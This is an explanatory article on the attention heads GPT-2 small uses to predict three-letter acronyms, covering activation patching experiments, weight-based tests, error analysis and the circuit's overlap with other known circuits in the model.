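# The acronym prediction circuit in GPT-2 small

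## What is the acronym task, and how was GPT-2 small tested on it?

Given a text like "The Chief Executive Officer (", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can continue with "CEO". *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) identifies eight attention heads in the model that appear to be mainly responsible for this prediction. Together they are called the acronym prediction circuit. The paper was presented at AISTATS 2024 and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts.

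The researchers' general motive was safety, because people were starting to use language models in areas such as medicine without understanding how the models arrive at their outputs. They picked acronyms because earlier studies of this kind had explained how a model predicts one token (a chunk of text that the model handles as a unit), whereas a three-letter acronym can take three tokens in a row.

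### GPT-2 small and the idea of a circuit

A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. For each token in the text, GPT-2 small holds a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts out encoding the token and its position, and twelve layers then add to it in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads (144 in total) and one MLP, and each of these components takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, while an MLP processes each position separately. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 8.11 is head 11 of layer 8.

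After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next. The relation is exponential, so a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

A circuit is a small subset of a model's components said to carry out one task. Researchers hope that a narrow skill, such as writing acronyms, depends almost entirely on a few of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

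### Activation patching

García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching to find out which components matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores each component's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with its stored output from the Louvre run. If the score for "Rome" drops and the score for "Paris" rises, that component carried information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for each component.

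Both prompts are English and both give the location of a landmark, so a component that handles only those facts has much the same output in either run, and patching it changes little. The choice of altered prompt therefore decides what the experiment can detect. For the acronym task the authors used three alterations. Take "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L:

- They replaced the current word, giving "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK".
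- They replaced the earlier words, giving "The Ego Icy Lender (CK".
- They replaced the earlier letters of the acronym, giving "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ".

The first alteration shows which components carry the letter itself. The other two show whether the prediction also draws on the words and letters that came before. (For the first letter of an acronym only the first alteration has any effect, since nothing precedes it.)

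The main alternative to swapping in real words is adding random noise to the tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods and found that they can identify different heads as important in the same model. They recommend swaps, partly because noise may put the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces.

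The acronym study patched outputs from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. This tests whether a component is necessary. The reverse, denoising, patches original outputs into a run on the altered prompt and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising is known to miss redundant components. If either of two heads can supply the letter alone, patching only one doesn't change the prediction, so neither head looks important.

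García-Carrasco and colleagues based the plan of their acronym study on *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of GPT-2 small, and followed the same stages of dataset, metric, patching and evaluation. The task in the earlier study, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, scored the model by how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one, traced the behaviour to 26 heads by patching, and checked how well those heads performed with all other heads disabled.

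### The 800 prompts

The dataset was used only for experiments, not to train GPT-2 small. Each word had to split into exactly two tokens, the first being the capital letter together with the space before it. "Cane" qualifies because it splits into " C" and "ane", but "Name" doesn't because GPT-2 has a single token for the whole word. Of the 6,775 common English nouns on a public list, 381 qualified. The usual example of an acronym, Chief Executive Officer, would almost certainly not qualify, because words that common have their own tokens.

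The dataset uses only acronyms that GPT-2 splits into three single-letter tokens. Of the 17,576 possible strings of three capitals, 2,740 meet this condition. The others contain a frequent string that has its own token, as "ABC" does. The dataset also excludes every acronym containing X, Q or U, because few common nouns begin with those letters, which leaves 1,154. At least one of these letters occurs in about 31% of all possible strings but in 58% of the 2,740, presumably because unusual letter combinations are less likely to have their own tokens.

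The paper says that each acronym was drawn from 152 possible ones, but does not explain why this is fewer than the 1,154 from the previous step. The 152 may be a mistake, or there may have been another filter, for example to remove acronyms containing letters for which no noun was left. The number somewhat affects how varied the prompts are. Drawing 800 times at random from 1,154 acronyms would cover about half of them, whereas drawing 800 times from 152 would use each about five times, with different nouns.

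For each acronym, the researchers then picked three random nouns with matching initials. They stopped at 800 prompts because of limited computing power, and note that 490 were enough for an earlier circuit study. In prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ", Ci is the capital letter of word i, Ti is the rest of that word, and Ai is letter i of the acronym.

| Label | Token | Letter the model should predict next |
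|---|---|---|
| – | The | – |
| C1 | " W" | – |
| T1 | reck | – |
| C2 | " V" | – |
| T2 | ibe | – |
| C3 | " Z" | – |
| T3 | ipper | – |
| – | " (" | W |
| A1 | W | V |
| A2 | V | Z |

The model predicts each letter from the position just before it. For letter i this is A(i-1), and for the first letter it is the opening bracket. All the prompts have the same layout, so each label always refers to the same position and results can be averaged across prompts. The table also shows that the task requires more than repeating earlier tokens, because the " W" in "Wreck" includes a space and the "W" in the acronym does not, which makes them different tokens to GPT-2.

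The word combinations are deliberately odd. GPT-2 small may well have seen "Central Processing Unit (CPU)" many times in training, and could complete it from memory. It is very unlikely to have seen "Wreck Vibe Zipper", so it has to use the words in the prompt to answer correctly. The researchers report the same results with invented words, each made of a capital letter followed by one to three random lower-case tokens. They mention this check only in passing, but it offers some reassurance that the strict noun filter did not produce the findings.

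### The logit difference

To score a prediction, García-Carrasco and colleagues take the logit of the correct letter and subtract the highest logit among the other capital letters. If aᵢ is the correct letter at place i, then

logit differenceᵢ = logit(aᵢ) − max logit(l), with the maximum taken over all capital letters l other than aᵢ.

A positive value means that the correct letter beats every other capital. Across all three letters and all 800 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 2.22.

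The authors translate this into a "probability difference" of about 90.2%, and the label is wrong. A logit difference of 2.22 makes the correct letter e^2.22, or about 9.2, times as probable as its strongest rival. If those two letters had all the probability between them, the correct one would get

1 / (1 + e^−2.22) = 0.902.

So the correct letter gets 90.2% of the combined probability of itself and the most likely incorrect letter. The incorrect letter gets the other 9.8%, about 80 percentage points less.

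The figure is only approximate even as a share, because an average of logit differences does not convert exactly into an average of probabilities. If one prompt has a difference of 0 and another has 4.44, the mean difference is 2.22, but the shares are 50% and 98.8%, which average 74%. The calculation also leaves out every other token in the vocabulary. In the IOI study, the mean logit difference was 3.56, but the right name had a mean probability of only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

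The acronym and IOI scores use different metrics, so the lower acronym score (2.22 against 3.56) doesn't show that GPT-2 small is worse at acronyms. The IOI metric compares the answer with one fixed competitor, while the acronym metric compares it with the highest-scoring of 25 letters, which is a stiffer test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a later study of the IOI task, converts a difference of about 3.5 into odds of 33 to 1, against roughly 9 to 1 for the acronym score. It would be more useful to compare how often the right answer scores higher, which Wang and colleagues report as 99.3% for IOI. The acronym paper supports its claim that GPT-2 small can do the task with only the average, which is good evidence of a general tendency but doesn't show how many of the 800 prompts the model gets wrong.

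For patching, the logit difference is still a sensible choice. The residual stream is a sum of what the components add to it, so each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logits. Its effect on probabilities is less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can fall either because the correct letter's logit falls or because a rival's rises. When "Tandem" replaces "Lender", a patch may lower the logit of L and raise that of T, and the logit difference combines the two effects.

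### Three letters or one prediction?

García-Carrasco and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody before them had tried to explain mechanistically how a model predicts several consecutive tokens. The significance of this depends on what counts as predicting several tokens, because their prompts always include the earlier letters. When they test the third letter of "Cane Knee Lender", the prompt ends in "(CK" whether or not GPT-2 small would have predicted the C and the K itself. They therefore study three single-token predictions, which are linked because the model can use the earlier letters to predict the later ones.

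Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, draws the relevant distinction. Let D stand for the amount by which a patch shifts the model's probabilities for a token. For a prompt p and a two-token answer t1, t2, there are two ways to measure the patch's effect:

- Next-token patching: D(t1 given p) + D(t2 given p and the *correct* t1).
- Joint-token patching: D(t1 given p) + the average of D(t2 given p and t1), taken over the first tokens that the unpatched model *itself generates*.

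Joint-token patching captures how one choice affects the next, but it takes a lot of computation for long answers. The acronym study uses next-token patching, measuring the logit difference instead of D and reporting each letter separately. It therefore cannot show what GPT-2 small does after its own mistake, such as whether predicting a wrong first letter leads it to get the second wrong. The prompts ending in "(BJ" come closest to testing this, but the experimenters chose the wrong letters at random and inserted them into the prompts.

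Later work by the same researchers fits this reading. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from 2024, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo supply the first two letters and test only the third, because they say the other two would add nothing relevant.

Acronyms are also an easy case of multi-token output, because each letter depends on its own word and not on later letters. Addition is harder because carries move from right to left, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained and analysed a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers and produces the six digits of the answer from left to right. They found that it handles 45 + 55 but is unreliable on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through several columns.

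Their paper dates from October 2023, the month of the AISTATS deadline, and it also explains an answer several tokens long. García-Carrasco and colleagues can therefore claim only the first such study of a language model trained on ordinary text. That claim is plausible, since Sun wrote as late as 2025 that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability dealt with single-token outputs.

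## Which attention heads write the letters, and when do they write the wrong one?

García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that carry the letter itself by using the prompts in which only the current word differs, such as "Tandem" in place of "Lender" in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK".

### Following the letter through the layers

They first replaced (patched) the residual stream at one position just before one layer, repeating this for every position and layer. In the early layers, the position that matters is Ci, the token for the word's capital letter. Patching there lowers the logit difference by up to 5. The unpatched average is 2.22, so a drop of 5 takes it well below zero, which means some other capital (presumably the T of "Tandem") now has a higher logit than the L.

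At layer 8, the effect starts to shift from Ci to A(i-1), the position from which the model predicts the letter. The information about the letter is at the word's position until then, and from layer 8 on the model increasingly copies it to the end of the prompt. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the heads that copy it should be in layers 8 to 11.

The researchers also patched the MLPs and found that they did not matter. They had expected this because they saw the task as mostly moving information. But the model also has to turn " L", with a space, into "L", without one, and an MLP could in principle do that, so the result was less predictable than the paper suggests. On these prompts, at least, no single MLP seems to be necessary.

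### The four letter mover heads

Next they patched each of the 144 heads separately. Four heads, which the researchers call letter mover heads, matter for all three letters. They are 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, one in each of the last four layers. Judging by the scale of the published plot, patching any one of them causes a drop of at most about 2 logits, compared with 5 for the residual stream at Ci. This is what one would expect if several heads contribute to the prediction.

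The drop is larger for the third letter than for the first. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that the model has seen two letters of the acronym by then, so its prediction is more confident, which leaves more room for a drop. If so, a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that a head contributes more to predicting that letter.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret for 8.11, because the other three heads come after it and read a residual stream that includes its output. Part of the drop from patching 8.11 may come from how those heads respond to the change.

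The attention patterns support the idea that these heads fetch the letter. At each position, a head divides a total attention of 1 among the current token and those before it. Averaged over the prompts, 8.11 attends from A(i-1) mainly to Ci, so it attends to the first word for the first letter, the second word for the second, and so on. Ci receives roughly half of the attention at best, since the plot's scale ends at 0.5. The plot leaves out the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, which probably receives some of the remaining attention.

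The other three heads are noisier. They generally attend more to the right capital letter than to the other two, but 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to T(i-1), the end of the previous word. The researchers think these two heads also carry information about the previous letter, which is relevant to how the heads find the right word.

Attention shows which tokens a head reads from but not what it does with them, so García-Carrasco and colleagues compared head 8.11's attention to each word's initial with how strongly its output favoured that letter. The more the head attended to an initial, the more it raised that letter's score.

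There is also some evidence from ordinary text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, auxiliary networks that break a layer's output into a small number of recurring patterns called features. For each head, they inspected the ten features to which it seemed to contribute most. They describe 10.10 as completing capital letters and 9.9 as copying, usually names. They also list capital-letter completion among the roles of layer 11, without naming a head. Head 8.11 is not in their table of notable heads, but this isn't strong evidence against it because they warn that ten features are too few to capture everything a head does. Their description of 10.10 suggests that it also completes capitals outside the unusual acronym prompts.

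### What a head writes when it attends to a letter

Two matrices of fixed weights describe most of what an attention head does. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes as a result. If a(q) is the attention that a head gives to position q, and x(q) is the vector it reads there, then

head output = sum over q of a(q) · x(q) · W_OV.

When the head gives all its attention to one token, the output is simply that token's vector multiplied by the OV matrix. One can therefore work out what a head would write for any token without running the model on a prompt. Let e(s) be the embedding of token s (the vector with which the model first represents it) and u(t) the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token t. Then

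score(s → t) = e(s) · W_OV · u(t)

estimates how much the head raises the logit of t when it attends fully to s.

García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated these scores for the capital letters, with and without a preceding space, as both inputs and outputs. This gives four 26-by-26 grids. If a head copies letters, the high scores should lie on the diagonal, where the input and output letters are the same.

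The diagonal appears only when the input has a preceding space, as the initials do in the prompts (" L", for example). It is faint for head 8.11 alone, but clear in the summed scores of all four letter mover heads.

The test uses only the weights, so the choice of nouns and prompts cannot have produced the pattern. The test also covers Q, U and X, which the researchers excluded from the dataset. So the four heads together have a general tendency to copy capital letters preceded by a space.

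The diagonal is clear in both grids with spaced inputs, whether or not the outputs have a space. Attending to " L" therefore seems to raise the logits of both " L" and "L", although the paper concludes that the heads translate " L" into "L". Something else may make the model prefer the version without a space after a bracket or another letter. The logit difference could not detect this, because it compares only capitals without a space.

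A sum can also hide large differences between heads. Four diagonal scores of 2.5 have the same total as scores of 9, 1, 0 and 0, where one head does nearly all the copying. The colour scale runs to about 2 for head 8.11 and about 10 for the sum. The diagonal is faint for 8.11 but clear for the sum, even on the larger scale, so most of the copying in this test must come from the other three heads. Adding the scores also assumes that all four heads attend fully to the same token, which they don't on real prompts.

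This seems to conflict with the paper's description of 8.11 as the main letter mover head. Much of 8.11's effect in the patching experiment may run through the later heads. Alternatively, the weight test may underestimate 8.11, because the test feeds in raw embeddings, whereas 8.11 reads vectors that eight layers have already modified. The second explanation fits better with the finding that, on real prompts, 8.11 raises a letter's score more when it attends more to that letter.

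Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a version of the weight test that avoids some of these problems. They score each head separately, and for most models they first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP. A head's score for an operation is the share of token pairs (s, t) for which t is among the head's k highest-scoring outputs for s across the entire vocabulary. They use k = 1 for copying and k = 10 for most other operations, and count a head as performing an operation if its score is at least 15%.

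They also checked whether such scores might merely reflect similarities between embeddings. GPT-2 xl, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads, and 250 of them passed the threshold for at least one operation. When they replaced the heads' weights with random numbers of similar size, only 5 did. The acronym paper reports no such control, although the lack of a clear diagonal for letters without a space provides a rough one.

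Elhelo and Geva then compared the weight scores with what the heads wrote on actual prompts. For copying in GPT-2 xl, the correlation was 0.95 when they forced each head to attend only to the word in question, and 0.65 when they let it attend normally. So weight scores can be a good guide to what a head writes when it attends only to a given token, but a weaker guide to what it writes when it attends normally.

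### Errors on the third letter

In their other 2024 paper, presented at IJCAI, García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for prompts on which GPT-2 small gets the third letter wrong. From a list of 91,000 nouns, they kept only those that are single tokens, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", so the initial is not a separate token. When they swapped the third word and patched each attention head, 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 had the largest effects, and they limited the rest of the analysis to these three.

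To find errors, they used an algorithm that starts from a prompt and changes only the third word:

1. It represents the word by its embedding, which it can adjust in small steps.
2. It finds the nearest embedding of a real noun and measures how far the correct letter is ahead of its strongest rival.
3. It adjusts the embedding from step 1 in the direction that should shrink this lead, and returns to step 2.
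4. After a fixed number of rounds, it outputs the nearest real noun.

The researchers repeated this until they had 1,000 prompts that the model got wrong. They then compared how often each letter was the correct answer in these prompts and in the original dataset, using

Δp = (share among errors − original share) / original share.

The result was about 6 for A and 3 for S. The formula gives the relative increase, so A's share of the errors was about seven times its share of the original prompts, and S's was about four times. For example, if A had been the answer in 5% of the original prompts, it would be the answer in about 35% of the errors. The paper instead describes the letters as 6 and 3 times more likely to appear among the errors.

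If the 1,000 prompts were a random sample of the model's errors, one could convert these figures directly into error rates, because

P(A | error) / P(A) = P(error | A) / P(error).

The model would then be seven times as likely to fail when the answer is A as it is on average. But the algorithm doesn't sample errors at random. It may find some words more easily than others, and the main text doesn't explain how it handles the correct answer when the new word starts with a different letter. The authors prefer their method to brute force because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. But with only one word to vary, they could have tried every noun on many prompts and measured the error rate for each letter directly.

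To trace the errors to particular heads, they used logit attribution. Since the model computes the logits from the final residual stream by a nearly linear operation (the exception is a normalisation step, which one can treat as approximately linear), each logit is roughly a sum of contributions from the components. For a head with output h, its contribution to the logit of token k is

logit attribution = u(k) · h.

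Subtracting a head's contribution to a rival letter's logit from its contribution to the correct letter's logit shows whether the head helped or hurt. Unlike activation patching, this measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later components.

On the errors where the answer was A, all three heads made negative contributions, and 10.10's was considerably larger than the others. This is partly because of how the researchers selected the prompts. Heads that normally supply most of the correct letter's lead will probably perform badly on prompts where that lead has disappeared. The more informative finding is that 10.10 consistently pushed towards Q, both when the answer was A and when it was S.

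The paper doesn't explain why the letter is Q. Head 10.10 may be copying it from elsewhere in the prompt. The dataset again requires each letter of the acronym to be a separate token, which favours strings with unusual letters, and the paper's example has Q as its second letter. In the earlier study, 10.10 often attended to the end of the previous word. If many of the 1,000 prompts contain a word like "Quick", the head may be attending to the wrong word. Repeating the analysis on prompts without a Q would test this.

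Head 10.10 might instead attend to the right word but write the wrong letter. Logit attribution uses only the head's output, so it cannot distinguish this from attending to the wrong word. The difference matters for fixing the error, because the fault could lie either in where the head attends or in what it reads or writes.

### Words that are a single token

Most common words, including those in "Chief Executive Officer", are single tokens. The OV test does not cover them, because its inputs are all separate letters. It shows how a head could turn " C" into "C", but not how the model gets a C from " Chief", which it receives as one token rather than as letters. The IJCAI experiments suggest that three of the same heads write the letter in such cases, but do not show how the letter becomes available to those heads.

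*Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that GPT-2's embeddings contain enough information to spell up to a third of its vocabulary correctly. First letters may be easier to recover than whole spellings. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on the embeddings of GPT-J, a larger model, detected first letters with a recall of 95.2%.

However, a classifier may be able to extract information that an attention head cannot. Once its attention is fixed, a head applies an essentially linear operation to what it reads. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract characters from the embeddings studied, and therefore uses a non-linear one. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, something non-linear must first convert the word into a form that lets a head read its first letter. The early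 MLPs are obvious candidates.

The results of Elhelo and Geva are compatible with this, since they passed the embeddings through the first MLP before testing whether heads map words to their first letters. In GPT-2 xl, only 4 of the 1,200 heads passed the threshold, and the best succeeded on 32% of words. GPT-2 xl was only 18% accurate at the task, so removing heads from it revealed little. The evidence is much clearer in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from another family. Removing 66 heads picked out by the weight test reduced its accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing random heads had no effect.

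This test used lower-case letters rather than capitals, and its reported results do not include GPT-2 small. The finding that MLPs don't matter for acronyms comes from prompts in which the tokenizer separated each word's initial from the rest of the word, so it may not hold for "Chief Executive Officer".

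## How do the heads find the right word?

A letter mover head copies the initial it attends to, so to continue "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" with L, it has to attend to "Lender" rather than "Cane" or "Knee". The last letter, K, is one possible clue, because it means the next letter should come from the word after "Knee". García-Carrasco and colleagues used their other two altered prompts, "The Ego Icy Lender (CK" and "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ", to test whether the heads use this clue.

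### Changing the earlier words

The researchers patched in the residual stream from "The Ego Icy Lender (CK". In the early layers, this had an effect at C(i-1), the initial of the previous word (here the " K" of "Knee"). The effect moved to Ci, the " L", around layers 1 and 2, and then to A(i-1) from about layer 5. It was fairly small, as the plot's scale ends at 1 logit, compared with 5 when the current word changes.

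They then patched the output of each head at Ci and at A(i-1) separately:

- At Ci, heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 stand out, but the scale ends at 0.1 logits, less than 5% of the average logit difference. The authors describe the effect as diffuse, so it isn't obvious where to draw the line between these three heads and the rest.
- At A(i-1), heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 matter most, on a scale that ends at 0.5. Two of these are letter mover heads, so they seem to carry information about the previous word as well as copying the next letter.

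The authors classify 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads, or "fuzzy" versions of them, because they attend mainly to the previous position. This doesn't quite explain the route from " K" to " L", because the token just before " L" is "nee". Either a fuzzy head attends two positions back, or one head copies the information from " K" to "nee" and a head in a later layer copies it to " L". Such a relay is possible because the three heads are in layers 1, 2 and 4. Patching only at Ci and A(i-1) would have missed the first half of the relay. The attention patterns of 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 provide some support for a relay, since these heads attend mostly to T(i-1) (here "nee") and Ci.

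### Changing the earlier letters

Patching from "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ" has a larger effect, on a scale that ends at 2 logits. The score drops at A(i-1) in every layer. This makes sense because the last letter is already at the position from which the model predicts the next one, so no head has to move it there. Patching at the earliest layer only replaces the embedding of K with that of J, so the drop there shows that changing the last letter is enough to lower the score, even when the letter before it stays the same.

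García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the letter mover heads can get information about the previous letter either directly from A(i-1) or from the previous word, by way of Ci. On this view, changing the earlier words has little effect because the K is still present at A(i-1).

If the two routes can replace each other, changing both the earlier words and the earlier letters, as in "The Ego Icy Lender (BJ", should lower the score by more than the sum of the drops from changing each alone. The paper lists a prompt with everything changed, "The Ego Icy Tandem (BJ", but that includes the current word, and the paper gives no results for it.

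Another possibility is that the model needs both routes because each supplies one side of a comparison. A head's attention depends on how well a *query*, computed at the current position, matches a *key*, computed at each position the head could attend to. The K at the end of the prompt could supply a query meaning roughly "the word after K", and the previous-token heads could give " L" a key meaning "comes after K". In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a circuit of this kind in a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers attach to functions.

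Matching can't fully explain how the heads find the right word, because changing either the words or the letters would break the match, yet changing the letters has a larger effect. Matching may still play a part, but patching a head's whole output can't show whether it does. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues used a finer method called path patching, which separately changes what one head contributes to another head's queries, keys or values.

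Some of the drop may also occur simply because "BJ" does not begin an acronym for "Cane Knee Lender", which could make GPT-2 small less likely to continue with an initial at all. A prompt like "The Cane Knee Lender (CC" would be a sharper test, because the model should favour K if the last letter directs the heads to the next word.

### Finding the first word

When the model predicts an acronym's first letter, there are no earlier letters in the acronym to work from, so García-Carrasco and colleagues reasoned that the letter mover heads must use information about position.

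The letter mover heads seem to make little use of positional embeddings, the most obvious source of information about a word's position. These are learned vectors, one for each position, that GPT-2 adds to the token embeddings at the start. The researchers swapped the positional embeddings of C1 and C3, which should have moved head 8.11's attention from the first word to the third if the head relied on them. Its attention barely changed, and the other swaps and the other letter mover heads gave similar results.

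They then turned to a less obvious source, the *causal mask*, which is the rule that a token can't attend to later ones. A token further along therefore has to divide its attention among more tokens. Suppose that a head attends equally to everything it can. At the nth token, counting the BOS token as the first, we have

attention to BOS = 1/n.

C1, C2 and C3 are the third, fifth and seventh tokens, so they give BOS 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 of their attention. BOS therefore contributes less to the head's output the further a token is from the start, and a later head can use this to estimate roughly how far along the token is.

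Other research shows that language models can get positions from the mask. Haviv, Ram and colleagues found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) that models trained with no positional embeddings perform about as well as standard ones, and that a token's approximate position can be recovered from their internal states. They conjecture that the mask lets the model infer how many tokens come before each one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the mask is essential for this because, with neither a mask nor positional embeddings, reordering the other tokens would not change what attention computes at a given position.

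GPT-2 small has positional embeddings, so these results show only that the model could use the alternative. The acronym researchers got the idea of looking for it from the docstring study, in which Heimersheim and Janiak found that swapping an early head's attention pattern between two positions reversed which of the two a later head attended to more, while swapping the positional embeddings had very little effect.

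### Swapping attention to the BOS token

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a similar test on acronyms:

1. For each head in the model, they swapped the amounts of attention that C1 and C3 give to the BOS token, and measured the change in logit difference. The effects are small, on a scale that ends at 0.1 logits.
2. They selected the heads for which the swap had lowered the score by at least 1%.
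3. They made the swap in all the selected heads at once and looked at where the letter mover heads now attended.

For the first letter, this affected 8.11 much more than swapping the positional embeddings did. When the researchers made both swaps together, 8.11's average preference moved from the first word to the third. The effects on the second and third letters were smaller, which would be expected if the model can also use the previous letter to predict them.

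This result is somewhat weaker than it looks because the researchers selected these heads after finding that swapping them lowered the score. Swapping all of them was therefore likely to disturb the letter mover heads in some way. The paper reports no comparison with an equal number of other heads. It also leaves out the heads for which the swap *raised* the score. The researchers speculate that these write in the opposite direction to stop the model becoming overconfident, but leave this to future work. Still, selecting heads for a lower score doesn't explain why attention should move to the third word in particular, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

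The swap may also put the heads into states that don't normally occur. The paper describes it as exchanging two numbers per head and doesn't mention rescaling the other attention values. If C1 gives BOS 0.8 of its attention and C3 gives it 0.6, then after the swap C1's attention adds up to 0.8 and C3's to 1.2, instead of 1.

Only the swap between C1 and C3 had a considerable effect. The paper suggests that the other pairs are too close together for a swap to matter much. This explains the C2–C3 result better than the C1–C2 result. If the heads attended equally to every token, swapping C1 and C2 would change the signal by 1/3 − 1/5 = 0.13, which is 70% of the 0.19 change for C1 and C3. Yet the paper describes the effect of the other swaps as almost negligible. Real heads don't attend equally to everything, and a later head could respond only to large changes, but the simple account predicts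 a more visible effect.

The model could also find the first word in these prompts without measuring distance. C1 always follows "The", so a previous-token head could mark it as the initial after "The". Adding other text before the prompt would help test how general the BOS signal is. With 100 extra tokens in front, C1 and C3 would be the 103rd and 107th tokens, and the difference between 1/103 and 1/107 is about 500 times smaller than the difference between 1/3 and 1/7. Most acronyms in ordinary text don't appear in the first sentence, so GPT-2 small probably needs something else to find the first word in those cases. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar test for IOI, longer prefixes left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the IOI circuit uses relative rather than absolute positions.

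García-Carrasco and colleagues write in their introduction that the heads get positional information mainly from attention "instead of the positional embeddings", but in their conclusion they write that it comes from both. The conclusion fits the results better, since head 8.11's preference moved to the third word when they combined the two swaps.

### The whole circuit on one prompt

Putting these results together, GPT-2 small seems to predict the L in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" roughly as follows:

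1. In the early layers, heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 bring information about "Knee" to the " L" of "Lender". Meanwhile, various heads give less attention to BOS from later positions, which leaves a rough signal of how far along each initial is.
2. The final K is already at the position from which the model predicts the next letter.
3. In layer 5, head 5.8 attends to "nee" and " L" and brings some more information about the previous word to that position.
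4. In layer 8, head 8.11 attends mainly to " L" and raises the logit of L.
5. In layers 9 to 11, heads 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 also attend to " L", less selectively, and raise the logit further. The L then has the highest logit of any capital.

For the first letter, the heads have no previous word or letter to use, so the position signal matters most. The patching experiments support the main movements of information in this account. The least certain part is how the K leads 8.11 to attend to " L" rather than " K", because no experiment isolates that step. The heads that supply the position signal are not among the eight, so the circuit may be incomplete.

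### Heads that also work on other tasks

Five of the eight heads also belong to the 26-head IOI circuit:

| Head | Role in predicting acronyms | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Previous-token head | None |
| 2.2 | Previous-token head | Previous-token head |
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | Previous-token head |
| 5.8 | Brings information about the previous word to A(i-1) | Fuzzy induction head |
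| 8.11 | Letter mover head | None |
| 9.9 | Letter mover head | Name mover head |
| 10.10 | Letter mover head | Backup name mover head |
| 11.4 | Letter mover head | None |

Eight heads picked at random from the 144 would include an average of 1.4 from the IOI circuit, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 200. The exact overlap depends on which heads each study counted as part of its circuit. Wang and colleagues say their choice of eight backup heads, which include 10.10, was partly arbitrary.

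The heads also play similar roles in the two tasks. In the IOI circuit, head 9.9 attends to a name and copies it. Head 10.10, a backup name mover head, does much the same, but mainly when the experimenter disables the regular name mover heads. On acronyms it contributes without this intervention, so "backup" describes its role in the IOI task rather than a fixed property of the head. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 also attend to the previous token more than any other heads do, so their role is not limited to either task.

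The overlap suggests that 5.8 may be doing ordinary induction. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "Cane Knee Lender (CK", the token after the earlier " K" is "nee", one of the two places where 5.8 mostly attends. Induction could produce this pattern if the head treats "K" and " K" as similar enough. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which would also help explain why 2.2 and 4.11 matter.

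Head 8.11, the main letter mover head, is not in the IOI circuit, but it is in the greater-than circuit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines unfinished sentences, such as one about a war that began in 1732. The sentence breaks off after the first two digits of the year the war ended, and the model should continue with a number above 32. The circuit's attention heads attend to the 32 and pass it on to MLPs, which make larger numbers more likely. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists eight such heads, including 8.11.

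Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found even more overlap in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. They compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Merullo and colleagues argue that models may build many behaviours from a fairly small set of general components.

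Two tasks can share heads without using the same algorithm. The IOI circuit depends on heads that detect a repeated name and steer attention away from it, and none of those steering heads is in the acronym circuit. The way the prompt combines the heads, rather than the heads themselves, seems to be specific to acronyms.

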